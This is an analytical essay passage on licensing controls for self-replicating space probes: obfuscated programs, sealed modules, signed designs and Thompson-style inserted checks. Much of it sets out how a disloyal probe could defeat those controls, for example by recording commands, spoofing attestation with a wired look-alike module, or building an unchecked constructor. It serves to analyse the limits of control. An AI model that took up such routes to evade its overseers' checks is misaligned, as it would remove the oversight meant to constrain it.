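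A line of machines that inspected itself anew in every generation would also have trouble staying accurate. Marletto (2014) argues in *Constructor Theory of Life* that, unless the laws of physics already contain the design, accurate self-reproduction requires a separate recipe that the machine copies faithfully while building the rest afresh. Without a recipe, the machine cannot tell whether a dent is damage or part of the design. The NASA report notes that a machine can compare its present structure with a stored description. That would catch a welded gate, but the probe would need a description it can read, and the only one here is encrypted.

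Freitas and Merkle answer Silcox by scattering the replication controls through the machine, which helps only if losing a control ruins the daughter. Suppose designers installed ten independent gates, any one of which could stop unlicensed copying. A self-inspecting probe that had lost three of them would still work normally and copy itself only when licensed, but its daughters would lack the same three gates. If each gate had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in each generation, a lineage would lose all ten after about 2,900 generations on average.

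If losing even one control is fatal, no such line gets started. All ten controls would have to fail in the same generation, which has a probability of 10^-30 if the failures are independent, and even then the daughter would work only if the failures left everything else intact. One way to make each loss fatal is to give each control a second job that the machine depends on. For example, the circuit that checks the licence might also time the fuel pumps. The drawback is that ordinary faults become more dangerous. At the same failure rate, about 1% of licensed daughters would not work when finished.

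Someone who redesigns the probe deliberately can work on one site at a time instead of waiting for ten accidents to happen at once. They can study the pump's timing on the parent, design a plain timer that does the same job, and test it on a bench before moving on to the next site. Suppose each of the ten sites has 100 possible replacements, of which one works. Testing the sites separately takes at most 1,000 trials. The maximum would rise to 100^10, or 10^20, only if the builder had to change all ten sites at once and every wrong combination failed in the same way, giving no clue to the fault.

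Designers could try to force that situation by making the controls depend on one another in obscure ways. But the probe has to diagnose and replace its own worn parts for thousands of years, and the knowledge it needs to repair a pump also helps it build one without the control. Scattering the controls is a very good defence against accidental loss, including the kind Silcox feared. Against a capable redesigner, it adds work roughly in proportion to the number of sites, and once one redesigned probe works, its descendants inherit the result without repeating that work.

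## Hiding the plans in obfuscated programs and sealed hardware

Encryption protects a blueprint only until the constructor needs it. After that, the probe has a readable plan that it can keep. An origin could try to avoid this by never giving the probe a readable plan. The probe would instead carry a program *P* that takes a licence *σ* and the latest sensor readings *r*, and returns one command at a time for the tools, such as "move the arm 2 millimetres left":

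*P*(*σ*, *r*) = the next command if *σ* is valid, and nothing otherwise.

The plan and the verifier are both inside *P*. The origin would either scramble *P* so that nobody can understand it or lock it in a sealed module. Either would be better than the gate in probe 17, which a builder can replace with a length of cable. To cut the verifier out of *P*, a builder would first have to find it.

### Black-box obfuscation

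An obfuscator *O* turns a program *P* into an unintelligible program, *O*(*P*). *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) sets three conditions. *O*(*P*) must compute the same function as *P*. It may be longer and slower, but only by a polynomial factor. And it must be a "virtual black box", which means that having its code is no more useful than being able to give it inputs and see the outputs.

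In symbols, for every feasible attacker *A* there must be a feasible program *S* such that

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*^*P* = 1]| ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is negligibly small. *A* gets the obfuscated code, while *S*^*P* can only run *P* on inputs of its choice. The output 1 means "yes" to some question about *P*, so the condition covers only what an attacker can learn one yes-or-no answer at a time.

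Barak and colleagues chose such a modest condition because stronger ones fail immediately. For instance, anyone who has *O*(*P*) can produce a working program for *P* by copying *O*(*P*), but someone who could only use *P* through a terminal couldn't if *P* is hard to learn from its outputs.

Even the modest condition is impossible to meet for all programs. The proof uses two secret random strings, *α* and *β*, of 128 bits each, and two short programs:

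- *C*(*x*) returns *β* if *x* = *α*, and 0 otherwise.
- *D*(*X*) takes the code of a program *X*, runs it on *α* for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is *β*, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can use each program only through a terminal will see nothing but zeros. To get any other output from *C*, they would have to guess *α*, which would take more than 10^18 years on average at a trillion guesses per second. They also can't write a program that makes *D* return 1, because they don't know *α* or *β*. So they can't tell *C* from a program *Z* that always returns 0.

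An attacker who has both programs runs *D* with the code of *C* as its input, and *D* returns 1. If the input were the code of *Z* instead, *D* would almost certainly return 0. This works however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled the programs, because the attacker only has to run them.

Barak and colleagues then combine the two into one program with a switch, *F*(0, *x*) = *C*(*x*) and *F*(1, *X*) = *D*(*X*). An attacker sets the switch to 0 in one copy of *F* and to 1 in another, and runs the second on the first. The program's own code is the input that exposes its secret. (If the program accepts only inputs of a fixed length, its obfuscated code may be too long to fit. Barak and colleagues solve this with pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.)

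Researchers have constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure by the usual definitions, but anyone who has a program that encrypts or signs with the secret key can compute the key from that program. So even if a cipher is secure, an obfuscated program containing its key may not hide the key.

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and a program that runs a factory doesn't need to accept its own code as input. The theorem therefore doesn't show that *P* would leak its plan. But it rules out an obfuscation method that works for every program, so the origin would need a reason specific to *P* to trust obfuscation.

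### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper suggested weaker definitions that the proof doesn't rule out. One of them, indistinguishability obfuscation, concerns two programs *P*₀ and *P*₁ of the same size that give the same output on every input. Nobody should be able to tell which of the two the obfuscator started from:

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*₀)) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*₁)) = 1]| ≤ *ε*.

The obfuscator can hide a plan if the licence is a random 128-bit string *L*. A function *G* stretches any 128-bit string into 256 bits that look random. The program contains *y* = *G*(*L*) and returns commands only for an input that *G* turns into *y*. If *y* is replaced with 256 truly random bits, nobody without *L* can notice the change. But *G* has at most 2^128 possible outputs out of 2^256 strings, so almost certainly no input makes the new program return commands. It then behaves exactly like a program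 of the same size with no plan in it, and the obfuscator hides any difference between those two. Without the licence, therefore, nobody can tell the obfuscated program from one that contains no plan.

Encryption protects the plan as well as obfuscation does until the licence arrives. After that, the obfuscated program still reveals no more than any other program of the same size that returns the same commands.

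Cryptographers spent almost twenty years looking for a secure construction. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, which they presented at a conference in 2021, built one on four assumptions:

- **Pairings.** In suitable groups with a pairing, nobody who has *g*, *g*^*a* and *g*^*b* can tell *g*^(*ab*) from a random element.
- **Learning with errors.** Nobody can tell the results of linear equations from random numbers if each result contains a small error. The lattice version of the licence depends on the same problem.
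- **Learning parity with noise.** This is similar, except that most of the results are exact and a small fraction are completely wrong.
- **Local generators.** A function can stretch a random string into a considerably longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

Each must hold against attackers who can take up to about 2^(*n*^*c*) steps, where *n* is the size of the problem and *c* is some positive constant.

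The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't contradict any of the four assumptions. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). For large *n*, this is bigger than *n*^*c* for any *c* below 1, so the attackers in the assumptions couldn't run the algorithm. They would also have to translate their equations into 3-SAT first, which adds variables.

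The unstructured lattices that Jain and colleagues need have also held up. They lack the structure that Anthropic's quantum attack exploits, and according to CIRG, other results from the same project strengthen the theoretical foundation of cryptography based on them.

*A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) improves attacks on noisy equations that each contain only *k* unknown bits. A 2024 construction by Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan uses such equations in place of the local generator. The attacks look for a small set of equations in which every unknown appears an even number of times, so that the unknowns cancel and only the errors are left. With 10,000 unknowns, five per equation, and one result in 1,000 wrong, earlier attacks of this kind needed roughly 100 million equations, and Bangachev's needs roughly 10 million. With fewer than about 300,000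 equations, small enough sets no longer exist. Nobody knows an efficient attack that works with between 300,000 and 10 million equations, so an origin could still choose safe values, though with a smaller margin than before.

Pairings are the weakest of the four. A large quantum computer would break them, and ordinary computers may now be a danger too. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that unreleased models had led researchers to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US post-quantum standards. The statement doesn't identify the cryptography, but the National Security Agency's list suggests elliptic curves, which pairings are built on. A later construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai drops learning with errors but keeps pairings, so it has the same weakness. An origin planning thousands of years ahead shouldn't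 rely on either construction.

Obfuscation is also too slow to be practical. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, estimates that the running time of the best-founded schemes is above *λ*^10, where *λ* is the security level in bits. For *λ* = 100, that is more than 10^20 steps. A newer lattice-based scheme called diamond iO runs much faster, but Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, says its assumptions are untested and its running time is still infeasible. AI systems are now finding faster algorithms for many old problems, so resting the case against obfuscation on its running time would be unwise.

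### Programs that run only once

Even if the origin has a fast and secure obfuscator, one licence can produce any number of copies of the probe. As Buterin points out, an obfuscated program can't prevent anyone from copying it, so it can't reliably keep a record of what it has already done. Probe 17 could save a copy of *O*(*P*) before the licence arrives, use the licence to build probe 18, then restore the saved copy and enter the same licence again. The restored program would have no record of the first use.

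To solve this, *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) adds a small hardware memory device that holds two keys, *k*₀ and *k*₁. When the device receives a bit *b*, it outputs *k*_*b* and destroys itself, so the other key is lost.

To use such devices, the origin writes its program as a circuit of simple gates and gives each wire two random keys, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. Each gate becomes a table of four encrypted entries. In the table for an AND gate, the two input keys that mean 1 open an entry containing the output wire's key for 1, and the other three combinations open entries containing its key for 0. Someone with one key for each input wire can open one entry per gate and compute the result without learning whether the intermediate keys mean 0 or 1. Each input bit has its own memory device, which holds the two keys for that bit and releases only one, so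 the program can run on only one input.

Matthew Green (2022), in a blog post also called *One-Time Programs*, explains that the device would be much simpler than a smartcard but nobody makes it. He and his colleagues looked for ways to get the same effect from hardware already in phones and cloud services.

A probe would use up about 500 billion of these devices if *P* had to respond to one 32-bit sensor reading per second for the 500 years that Kowald allows for the first copies. The child would need its own supply, and somebody would have to write both keys into every device. If the parent's factory does that, it can record the keys as it writes them, or leave out the part that destroys the device.

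In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed another way to stop copying, which is to store the program in a quantum state that nobody can duplicate in general. The holder could run the program many times but could not turn it into two working programs. This can't protect a program whose behaviour people can learn from its outputs, and other researchers have since found some unlearnable programs that it can't protect either. Known constructions cover special kinds of program or depend on further assumptions. The quantum state would also have to survive a flight of thousands of years. Quantum copy-protection would prevent licensed copying too, because the parent couldn't give its child the program without losing it, so the origin would have to deliver a new quantum state for every licensed child.

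### Recording the commands

None of these methods hides the commands. A motor needs a specific current and a furnace needs a specific amount of heat, so *P* must eventually output plain commands. Anyone who can attach a recorder to the cables can save these commands during a licensed build and replay them later without *P* or a licence. Recording them doesn't break the obfuscation, because even the black-box definition lets an attacker see every output.

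The recording would be large but manageable. If 10,000 motors and heaters each receive 1,000 commands of 16 bits per second for 500 years, the total is about 2.5 × 10^18 bits, or 300,000 terabytes. Most of it would be repetition, since the commands for the ten-thousandth bolt are almost the same as those for the first. The NASA group estimated that the whole program of a lunar factory would be more than two million times smaller.

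An unedited recording would produce a child with a working check. But whoever made it can see which commands produce the gate, replace them with commands for a piece of cable, and put the edited recording on the child's tape. The edited recording does the same job as *D′*. The recording also contains much that an inspector can't learn from a finished machine, such as how fast the furnace draws out the mould of a turbine blade.

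Copy protection for music and film failed in a similar way. However well a company encrypts a song, the listener's equipment has to turn it into sound, and a microphone can record sound. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft assumed that any widely distributed work will reach some fraction of users in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. They used the phrase "break once, break everywhere" for the result, which is that one person who breaks the protection can therefore supply everyone, including people who could never have broken it themselves.

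The comparison with probes is imperfect because probes light-years apart have slow connections, and a recording might take centuries to reach the nearest neighbour. But replicators don't need a network to spread the recording, since each probe can pass it to its copies. If one probe in a billion made such a recording, about 100 of Wiley's 100 billion probes would have one, and each could start an unlicensed line.

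Biddle and colleagues concluded that sellers would do better to compete with illegal copies on convenience and price than to add more security. An origin could similarly reduce its probes' need to make recordings by issuing licences promptly, though distance limits how quickly it can do so.

### Commands that fit only one machine

Commands recorded on one machine may not work on another. Suppose the parent's arm always moves 0.3 millimetres too far. To cut a bar at 50 millimetres, *P* commands 49.7. The child's arm stops 0.2 millimetres short, so the same command would cut its bar at 49.5. Ore varies too, and a heating schedule that suits one batch may ruin the next. If *P* calculates every command from fresh measurements of the machine and the material, a recording is reliable only for the build it came from.

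This would defeat simple playback, but a more careful builder would record each command's result along with the command. If the finished bar measures 50 millimetres and test movements show that the child's arm stops 0.2 millimetres short, the right command for that arm is 50.2. The same method works for a furnace if the builder records the temperature the furnace reached instead of the power it used. Factories routinely do this with controllers that adjust a machine until it reaches a set value.

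The builder can also try to learn the rule that *P* uses. The sensor cables run through the probe, so its controller can feed *P* made-up readings and see how the commands change. If a command is a weighted sum of 50 readings plus a constant, 51 well-chosen trials reveal the whole rule. Barak and colleagues note that when people can learn a function exactly from its outputs, black-box obfuscation hides nothing about it.

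One-time programs would prevent a builder from running the same program repeatedly. But a single licensed build includes thousands of similar parts made from slightly different material, and each part gives the builder another example of the rule for adjusting to the material. The builder can also do without the rule by refining the next batch of metal until it matches the batch already recorded.

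Calibration hinders copying most where tiny differences ruin the product and nobody understands why, as might happen in chipmaking. Even there, a recording gives an experimenter settings that once worked, which are a much better starting point than a finished chip alone. So calibration, like a secret recipe, can only delay a capable builder.

The origin could instead encrypt the commands all the way into sealed motors. But a sensor beside the cable could still measure the current, and a camera could record the movement. The parent's factory also makes the child's motors, and it could build ones that accept unencrypted commands.

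### From the parent's sealed module to the child's

In the hardware version of the proposal, *P* runs inside a sealed module that erases its memory if anyone opens it. Unlike software, a sealed module can keep a reliable list of used licences. The origin builds the first one at home, under its own control. *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens*, by Goyal, Ishai and colleagues, describes the same situation for one-time programs, where an honest sender gives sealed devices to a receiver who may be malicious. This matches probe 17's own module, with the origin as the honest sender and the probe as the receiver. But probe 18's module is built by probe 17, the machine that the seal is supposed to guard against.

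The parent's module, *A*, should verify that the child's module, *B*, is genuine before handing over its secrets. Phones and servers use attestation for this, in which a device proves its identity remotely. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each device and certifies the matching public key. To check a device later, someone sends it a random number, which it signs with the secret key. A valid signature shows that the responder has the key, but not what kind of object the responder is. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted an attestation key from SGX, a protected area in Intel processors. Ordinary software with such a key can pass as software running inside the protected area.

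A replicating probe's factory doesn't even need to steal a key:

1. *A* directs the factory as it builds *B*.
2. The factory adds a fine wire from the memory to a socket on the outside of the case. The result is a look-alike, *B′*.
3. *B′* starts up and generates its own secret and public keys, as *B* would.
4. *A* sends *B′* a random number. *B′* signs it, and *A* verifies the signature.
5. *A* encrypts *P* with *B′*'s public key and sends it.
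6. *B′* decrypts *P*, and the probe's controller reads it through the socket.

*B′* has the same circuits as *B* and runs the same program, so it gives the same answers with the same probabilities. For any test that consists only of messages,

Pr[*A* accepts *B′*] = Pr[*A* accepts *B*].

A longer key or a better protocol can't change this, because a test that rejected *B′* would also reject *B*. Nobody has to forge a signature, and the probe never opens *A*.

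The factory could find where to attach the wire by taking a new module apart. The seal would not prevent this, because an empty module has no secrets to erase. If *A* does not direct the building of a replacement, the factory can replay the commands it recorded for the first module.

*A* could also examine the child's module physically, for example by X-ray. But the X-ray machine belongs to the probe, which could send *A* a false image. The probe could also present a genuine *B* for the examination and connect *B′* for the key exchange. Locks on nuclear weapons don't have this problem because someone who steals a weapon doesn't make the lock for the next one.

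### What would make the chain hold

The secret can pass safely from parent to child only if the parent makes *B* by a process that the rest of the probe can neither observe nor alter. In practice, this would require a sealed factory. Inside it, *A* would make *B*, use its own instruments to inspect *B*, load the secrets, and release *B* only when *B*'s seal was complete. Nothing outside could add the wire, so *B′* would never exist.

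Such a factory would have to satisfy at least four conditions:

- **It can make its own successor.** The child needs a sealed factory too, so the parent's must produce every tool it contains, including the chipmaking equipment, without ordering a critical part from outside.
- **It can test what comes in.** The outer probe supplies the ore, power and cooling, and could tamper with any of them.
- **The seal outlasts the probe's tools.** The same probe can cut rock and build spacecraft, and it may have thousands of years to work on the seal. Repairs would have to come from inside.
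- **The child needs what the sealed factory makes.** If an ordinary computer and plain motors can run a constructor, an unlicensed copy doesn't need *B* or anything in it.

The first condition makes the sealed part very large. A module the size of a book might hold *P*, but a factory that can refine metals, make chips and reproduce itself would make up most of a self-replicating probe. The larger the sealed part is, the more pipes, cables and doors the seal has to cover.

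The third condition has to hold in every probe, because every seal protects the same plan. If designers met the fourth condition, the sealed factory would control what the probe could build even if everyone could read the plans.

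## Constructors that build only approved designs

Suppose everyone can read both *D* and *D′*, but no constructor will build from *D′*. Premise 4 is then false, because a constructor that can build the probe can't build the same probe without the check.

Designers could try three ways to stop a constructor from building copies that lack the check. The constructor could inspect each design and refuse any whose product would copy itself without a licence. It could build only from designs that the origin has signed. Or it could add the check to whatever it builds, even if the blueprint leaves it out.

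### Inspecting a design for what its product will do

A constructor could recognise *D′* by its fingerprint, but it would miss a version with one cable lengthened by a millimetre, which would work just as well but whose file would have a different fingerprint. An inspector therefore has to judge what the product will do, and no test can do this correctly in every case if the product contains a programmable computer.

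This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about properties of a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for each possible input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never orders a new probe without a valid licence" is such a property.

A short argument proves the theorem for this case. Suppose *T* is a perfect inspector, a program that reads the text of any controller and always outputs "safe" or "unsafe" correctly. A builder writes a controller *X* that contains *T* and can also produce its own complete text, which is possible by von Neumann's method. *X* works as follows:

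1. It runs *T* on the text of *X*.
2. If *T* outputs "safe", *X* orders a new probe without a licence.
3. If *T* outputs "unsafe", *X* shuts down and never orders anything.

Both outputs are wrong, so a perfect inspector can't exist.

The theorem still allows an inspector that refuses every design it can't establish to be safe. It would refuse *X*, but nobody needs *X*. Designers could also keep most products simple enough to test completely. A pump controller with 100 possible states and a fixed table of transitions is easy to examine state by state. In principle, the same method works for every real computer because its memory is finite, but even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10^301 possible states, which is too many to examine.

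A constructor could also demand a proof with each design. In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program includes a proof that the program obeys a stated rule. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, since a small program can verify the proof step by step.

A bigger problem is that the proof has to cover the machine as well as its program. Someone might prove that a controller never sends the order "build a probe" without a valid licence. But if the same controller also runs an arm that replaces worn pumps, the proof leaves open whether that arm could still assemble a second constructor. To rule that out, the inspector would need an accurate model of everything the product could do with every tool and material within reach. A simple part such as a steel beam has no behaviour to inspect, and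 the inspector can't tell from its design whether it will end up in a shed or a probe.

### Printers that refuse to make guns

People have used 3D printers, which build objects in layers from digital files, to make guns without serial numbers, and some US states want the printers to inspect designs. New York's governor signed the first such law on 27 May 2026, as part of the budget bill listed in LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a printer must run every file through a detection algorithm and print only those that wouldn't produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law also covers machines that cut objects out of a block.

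The New York requirement isn't in force yet. A group of experts has a year to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to issue rules. The ban on selling printers without the technology starts a year after that and exempts licensed gunsmiths, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). If the experts find that blocking isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until they find that it is.

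California's law depends even more on whether the technology works. The governor approved it on 26 September. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), manufacturers don't have to do anything until ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible. The state would then have up to two years to write rules, and manufacturers would have another year to comply. If ASTM has published no such standard by July 2029, the state can stop looking for one. Morales (2026) adds in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that existing machines are exempt. The versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that earlier drafts would also have made it a crime to disable the blocking in order to make guns, but legislators removed that provision.

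The strictest wording was in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026), which called for blocking that even "a user with significant technical skill" couldn't defeat. BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) records the bill as dead on 12 March. The legislature passed a different bill, which Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* describes as aimed at intent, with little effect on ordinary printing.

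The New York and California approach compares each file with a library of gun parts and rejects anything similar. In *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), an employee of Physna, which makes such software, said that geometric search is mature and ready for this use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, disagreed in an April 2026 article, arguing that users can easily alter a design, split it into segments, or finish the part after printing. A banknote is one specific design, whereas endless shapes can perform the few mechanical functions of a gun. Harmless objects can also look like gun parts. EFF's Rory Mir told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble the part that turns a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun.

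In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) concludes that detection can never work, so ASTM will never issue a standard. He argues that if the software lets people print a model of a hand drill, gun designers will make guns that look like drills. Stevenson is probably right about determined designers, but legislators weren't asking for software that catches every gun file. The June draft described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) prohibited any standard that required this. Software that recognises popular files would still stop people who can download a design but can't change it.

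A law that halved the number of printed guns would be a considerable success, but stopping half the attempts to build an unlicensed probe would achieve very little, because the first probe built can copy itself.

Some printers can also make many of their own parts. The RepRap project, which began in 2005, designed an open-source printer that prints roughly half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts, and many desktop printers descend from it. The required blocking technology would correctly allow a printer to make the plastic brackets for a second printer, since none of them resembles a gun part. The owner could then add motors and a control board, install software without the blocking, and print designs that the first printer would reject.

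Lawmakers could respond by regulating the sale of control boards, because a desktop printer can't make the computer chips they need. A self-replicating probe has to make its own chips, so the origin couldn't rely on controlling sales.

### Building only from signed designs

A constructor can avoid judging behaviour by building only from files that the origin has signed. For each order, it computes the file's fingerprint and looks for it on a signed list. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the test examines the design's text rather than the product's behaviour. A list of 10,000 designs with 32-byte fingerprints would take only 320 kilobytes.

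The licence for probe 18 already specified the fingerprint of one blueprint. A signed list of approved designs applies the same rule to every pump, beam and circuit board, so a probe can't order an ungated constructor by labelling it factory equipment. If constructors do all the building, every new constructor will also build only listed designs, because the list contains no design for a constructor that builds anything else.

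But a probe also needs arms to load ore, clear jams and replace worn parts, and an arm that can bolt a pump into place can bolt together other things. The list limits only what the constructor makes, so it doesn't stop an arm from assembling those products into something unapproved. The origin could extend the list to arm movements, but it would have to foresee every repair over thousands of years and approve the movements for each.

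The probe can also combine approved parts in unapproved ways. Every part of a constructor has to be on the list, because the probe needs those parts for repairs and for its licensed children. An arm can assemble them without the gate, using an approved length of cable in its place. The origin can't forbid every bad combination individually, because with 50 kinds of part there are about 10^34 ways to put 20 parts in a row, and rows are only one possible arrangement.

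Listing only complete machines would not solve this, since the probe could take approved machines apart and use their pieces. Designers could make electronic parts stop working when they detect an unrecognized part, as some office printers do with ink cartridges. That would make assembly harder, but a builder could replace the part that does the detecting, and structural parts such as steel beams cannot run such a test.

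Reprogramming is a further weakness, because a signature on a computer's design does not cover programs loaded later. The origin could require every computer to run only signed programs, as phones and game consoles already do. People have often got round the restriction on those devices by exploiting faults in the approved programs, without forging a signature.

Even a faultless signed program may be too flexible. Suppose the approved program for an arm reads a list of positions from a file and moves to each one. The program never changes, but whoever writes the file decides what the arm builds. In von Neumann's design, too, the constructor stays the same and the tape determines the product. Signing a program that follows any tape therefore does not limit what the machine can make. To restrict the arm, the origin would also have to sign the files, including every small correction for something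 like a bolt that is out of place.

### A constructor that adds the check to everything

A constructor could ignore the absence of the check in *D′* and put one in anyway. A famous trick in software shows how this might work. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people write, into machine code, which a computer runs. Compiler writers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so an older version of the compiler has to translate the new one. The computer scientist Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, used this to hide a password in Unix, an operating system he had helped to create:

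1. He changed the compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and translated it wrongly. The resulting program accepted each user's password and also one that Thompson had chosen.
2. He added a second change, so that the compiler recognised its own source code and inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He translated this altered source code once and installed the result as the official compiler.
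4. He removed both changes from the source code.

Anyone who then read the compiler's source code would find nothing wrong with it. But when the installed compiler translated that code, it produced another compiler with both changes. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they didn't entirely create themselves, however carefully they study its source.

In a probe, the origin would be the one to use the trick, and the hidden addition would be the check. Let *W* be a mechanism in the constructor that recognises the design of any other constructor and adds *V*, *G* and *W* to it. When this constructor reads *b(M)*, it builds

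*M* + *V* + *G* + *W*.

Deleting the check from the tape no longer removes it from the machine's descendants. Each machine builds a check into its child even if the tape doesn't describe one, whereas in von Neumann's scheme the tape passes the design to the next generation.

The weak point of *W* is that it would have to recognise every possible constructor. Thompson's compiler looked for particular patterns in two known programs, and it could have missed a login program written in an unfamiliar way. Recognising a constructor requires judging what a machine can do, so *W* faces the same difficulty as the inspector. Adding a check to every product would avoid the need for recognition, but some products, such as a crucible or a file, have no power supply for a gate to cut.

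The chain can also break by accident. According to the notes *Trusting Trust*, Thompson used his altered compiler within his organisation, but a small mistake made it grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Somebody rebuilt the compiler from assembly language to fix the problem and unintentionally removed the hidden code. If *W* exists only in the hardware and fails in one probe, that probe's descendants will lack it too. Describing *W* on the tape as well would repair such accidents, but a builder could delete the description.

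David Wheeler, who worked out a systematic answer to Thompson's trick in the 2000s, called it diverse double-compiling. Let *S* be the compiler's source code, *A* the suspect compiler, and *R* an unrelated compiler for the same language. *A* is supposed to be what *S* produces when it compiles itself. The procedure is:

1. Translate *S* with *R*. The result, *A*₁, contains different machine code from *A*, because *R* translates differently, but it should do what *S* specifies.
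2. Translate *S* with *A*₁ to get *A*₂.
3. Compare *A*₂ with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* inserts no hidden code, *A* and *A*₂ should be identical, because both come from the same source code, translated by programs that follow the same rules. Translation must not depend on chance or on details such as the time of day. If *A* inserts hidden code and *R* doesn't, *A* and *A*₂ differ. *R* may have faults of its own, provided it doesn't tamper with *S* in the same way. Wheeler's method found no tampering in the GCC compiler and detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

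The method detects hidden code and also gives its user *A*₂, a working compiler without that code. Wheeler meant it to protect people from an attacker, but in a probe it would help a disloyal controller, which could give *b(M)* to an unrelated constructor and get *M* without the check.

The controller would first need an unrelated constructor. Programmers who don't trust any existing compiler can start from a seed, a program small enough to read in full, and use each program to build a slightly more capable one. In 2023 the GNU Guix project built its software this way from a 357-byte program, although the process still ran on an existing operating system.

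Machine tools allow something similar. In the 1980s David Gingery published a series of books that taught hobbyists to build a metalworking shop from scrap. The reader makes a charcoal foundry, casts the parts of a lathe, and uses the lathe to help make a shaper, a milling machine and other tools. A probe could have its constructor make crucibles and files, which *W* would have no reason to alter, and then use its arms to make a crude lathe.

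It probably wouldn't need to start with anything so primitive. The constructor will supply motors, bearings and chips without a check, since none of these is a constructor, and the arms can assemble them. The resulting machine could be slow and inaccurate, because it would only have to build one working *M* from *b(M)*, and that *M* could make the rest.

### What restriction costs the probe

A probe will find ores, temperatures and levels of sunlight that its designers didn't expect. Suppose the approved turbine needs a metal that is scarce at the probe's destination. Using a different alloy may require thicker blades, which need stronger bearings, which need a new casing. With a strict list, the origin has to approve every change. For a probe 1,000 light-years away, ten rounds of questions and answers would take 20,000 years.

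The origin could sign templates to reduce the delay. A template might permit beams from 1 to 10 metres long in any of 40 alloys, and the constructor can easily check that an order falls within those limits. But a template with 20 settings and ten values for each covers 10^20 designs, too many for anyone to check individually for danger. Templates also help only with variations that the origin foresaw.

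Freitas and Merkle expect that less abstract instructions generally make a replicator safer. An instruction such as "Move the arm 2 millimetres left" leaves the machine nothing to decide. "Make a pump that works with this ore" lets it adapt to unexpected conditions, but also lets it choose a design the origin never considered. A machine that can redesign a turbine for an unfamiliar metal can almost certainly replace a switch with a piece of cable.

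So a constructor too limited to remove the check may be too limited to survive at many stars. The line may still continue if each probe sends out enough children. If each sends out *n* licensed children and a fraction *f* of them can reproduce where they arrive, the average number of working probes is multiplied by *nf* each generation. Suppose a restricted probe succeeds at only 40% of stars. With two children each, the factor is 0.8, and after 20 generations the average falls to about 1% of its starting value. With three children each, the factor is 1.2, and the average grows about 38-fold. The origin could accept many failures in exchange for tighter control if enough stars suit the approved designs. But if the missing metal is scarce throughout a region, all the probes there will fail, and extra children won't help.

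An origin might forbid only constructors that can copy themselves, hoping to lose less. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that the ability to self-replicate is a poor guide to the danger of either a runaway or a hijacking. It compares two imaginary desktop factories that make exactly the same range of products. Machine 1 makes tiny standard blocks from simple chemicals such as acetylene, then assembles them. Machine 2 only assembles blocks, which it gets in ready-made cassettes.

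Machine 2 does perhaps a tenth of the work, and designers could fairly easily make it out of blocks, which would let it copy itself. Machine 1 would need about 100 times as much machinery to copy itself. Yet a hostile government that wanted its own nanotechnology would learn and gain far more from machine 1, which can also build machine 2. A ban on self-replication would therefore forbid machine 2 but permit machine 1, which is more dangerous.

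Self-replication has some value as a criterion, although the Foresight Institute calls it essentially worthless. If someone left a huge store of cassettes unguarded, machine 2 could keep doubling its numbers, and a single machine 1 couldn't. But the example shows why a ban on self-copying would be the wrong restriction for a probe. A constructor that can't build another constructor may still supply every part of one to an arm that can, while Langton's loop copies itself but would be of little use to a hijacker.

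The example also suggests restricting the materials a constructor can use instead of the designs it can build. Machine 2 accepts any arrangement of blocks, including one for another machine 2, but it can't build anything once the cassettes run out.

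## Parts and signals the probe cannot make for itself

A probe that needs a computer chip and cannot make one has to stop copying itself, however someone edits its blueprint. Replacing a switch with a piece of cable removes the gate but doesn't produce a chip. The origin could therefore design probes that can make every necessary part except one, and supply that part itself.

### Closure and vitamin parts

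Closure is the share of its own parts, by mass or by kind, that a replicator can make from local materials. According to Freitas and Merkle, an engineer would test for full closure by breaking the factory down into its parts and asking whether the original factory could make every one. The NASA group added that the factory must make enough of each part, and fast enough. A factory that makes eight bearings a year and wears out ten will eventually stop.

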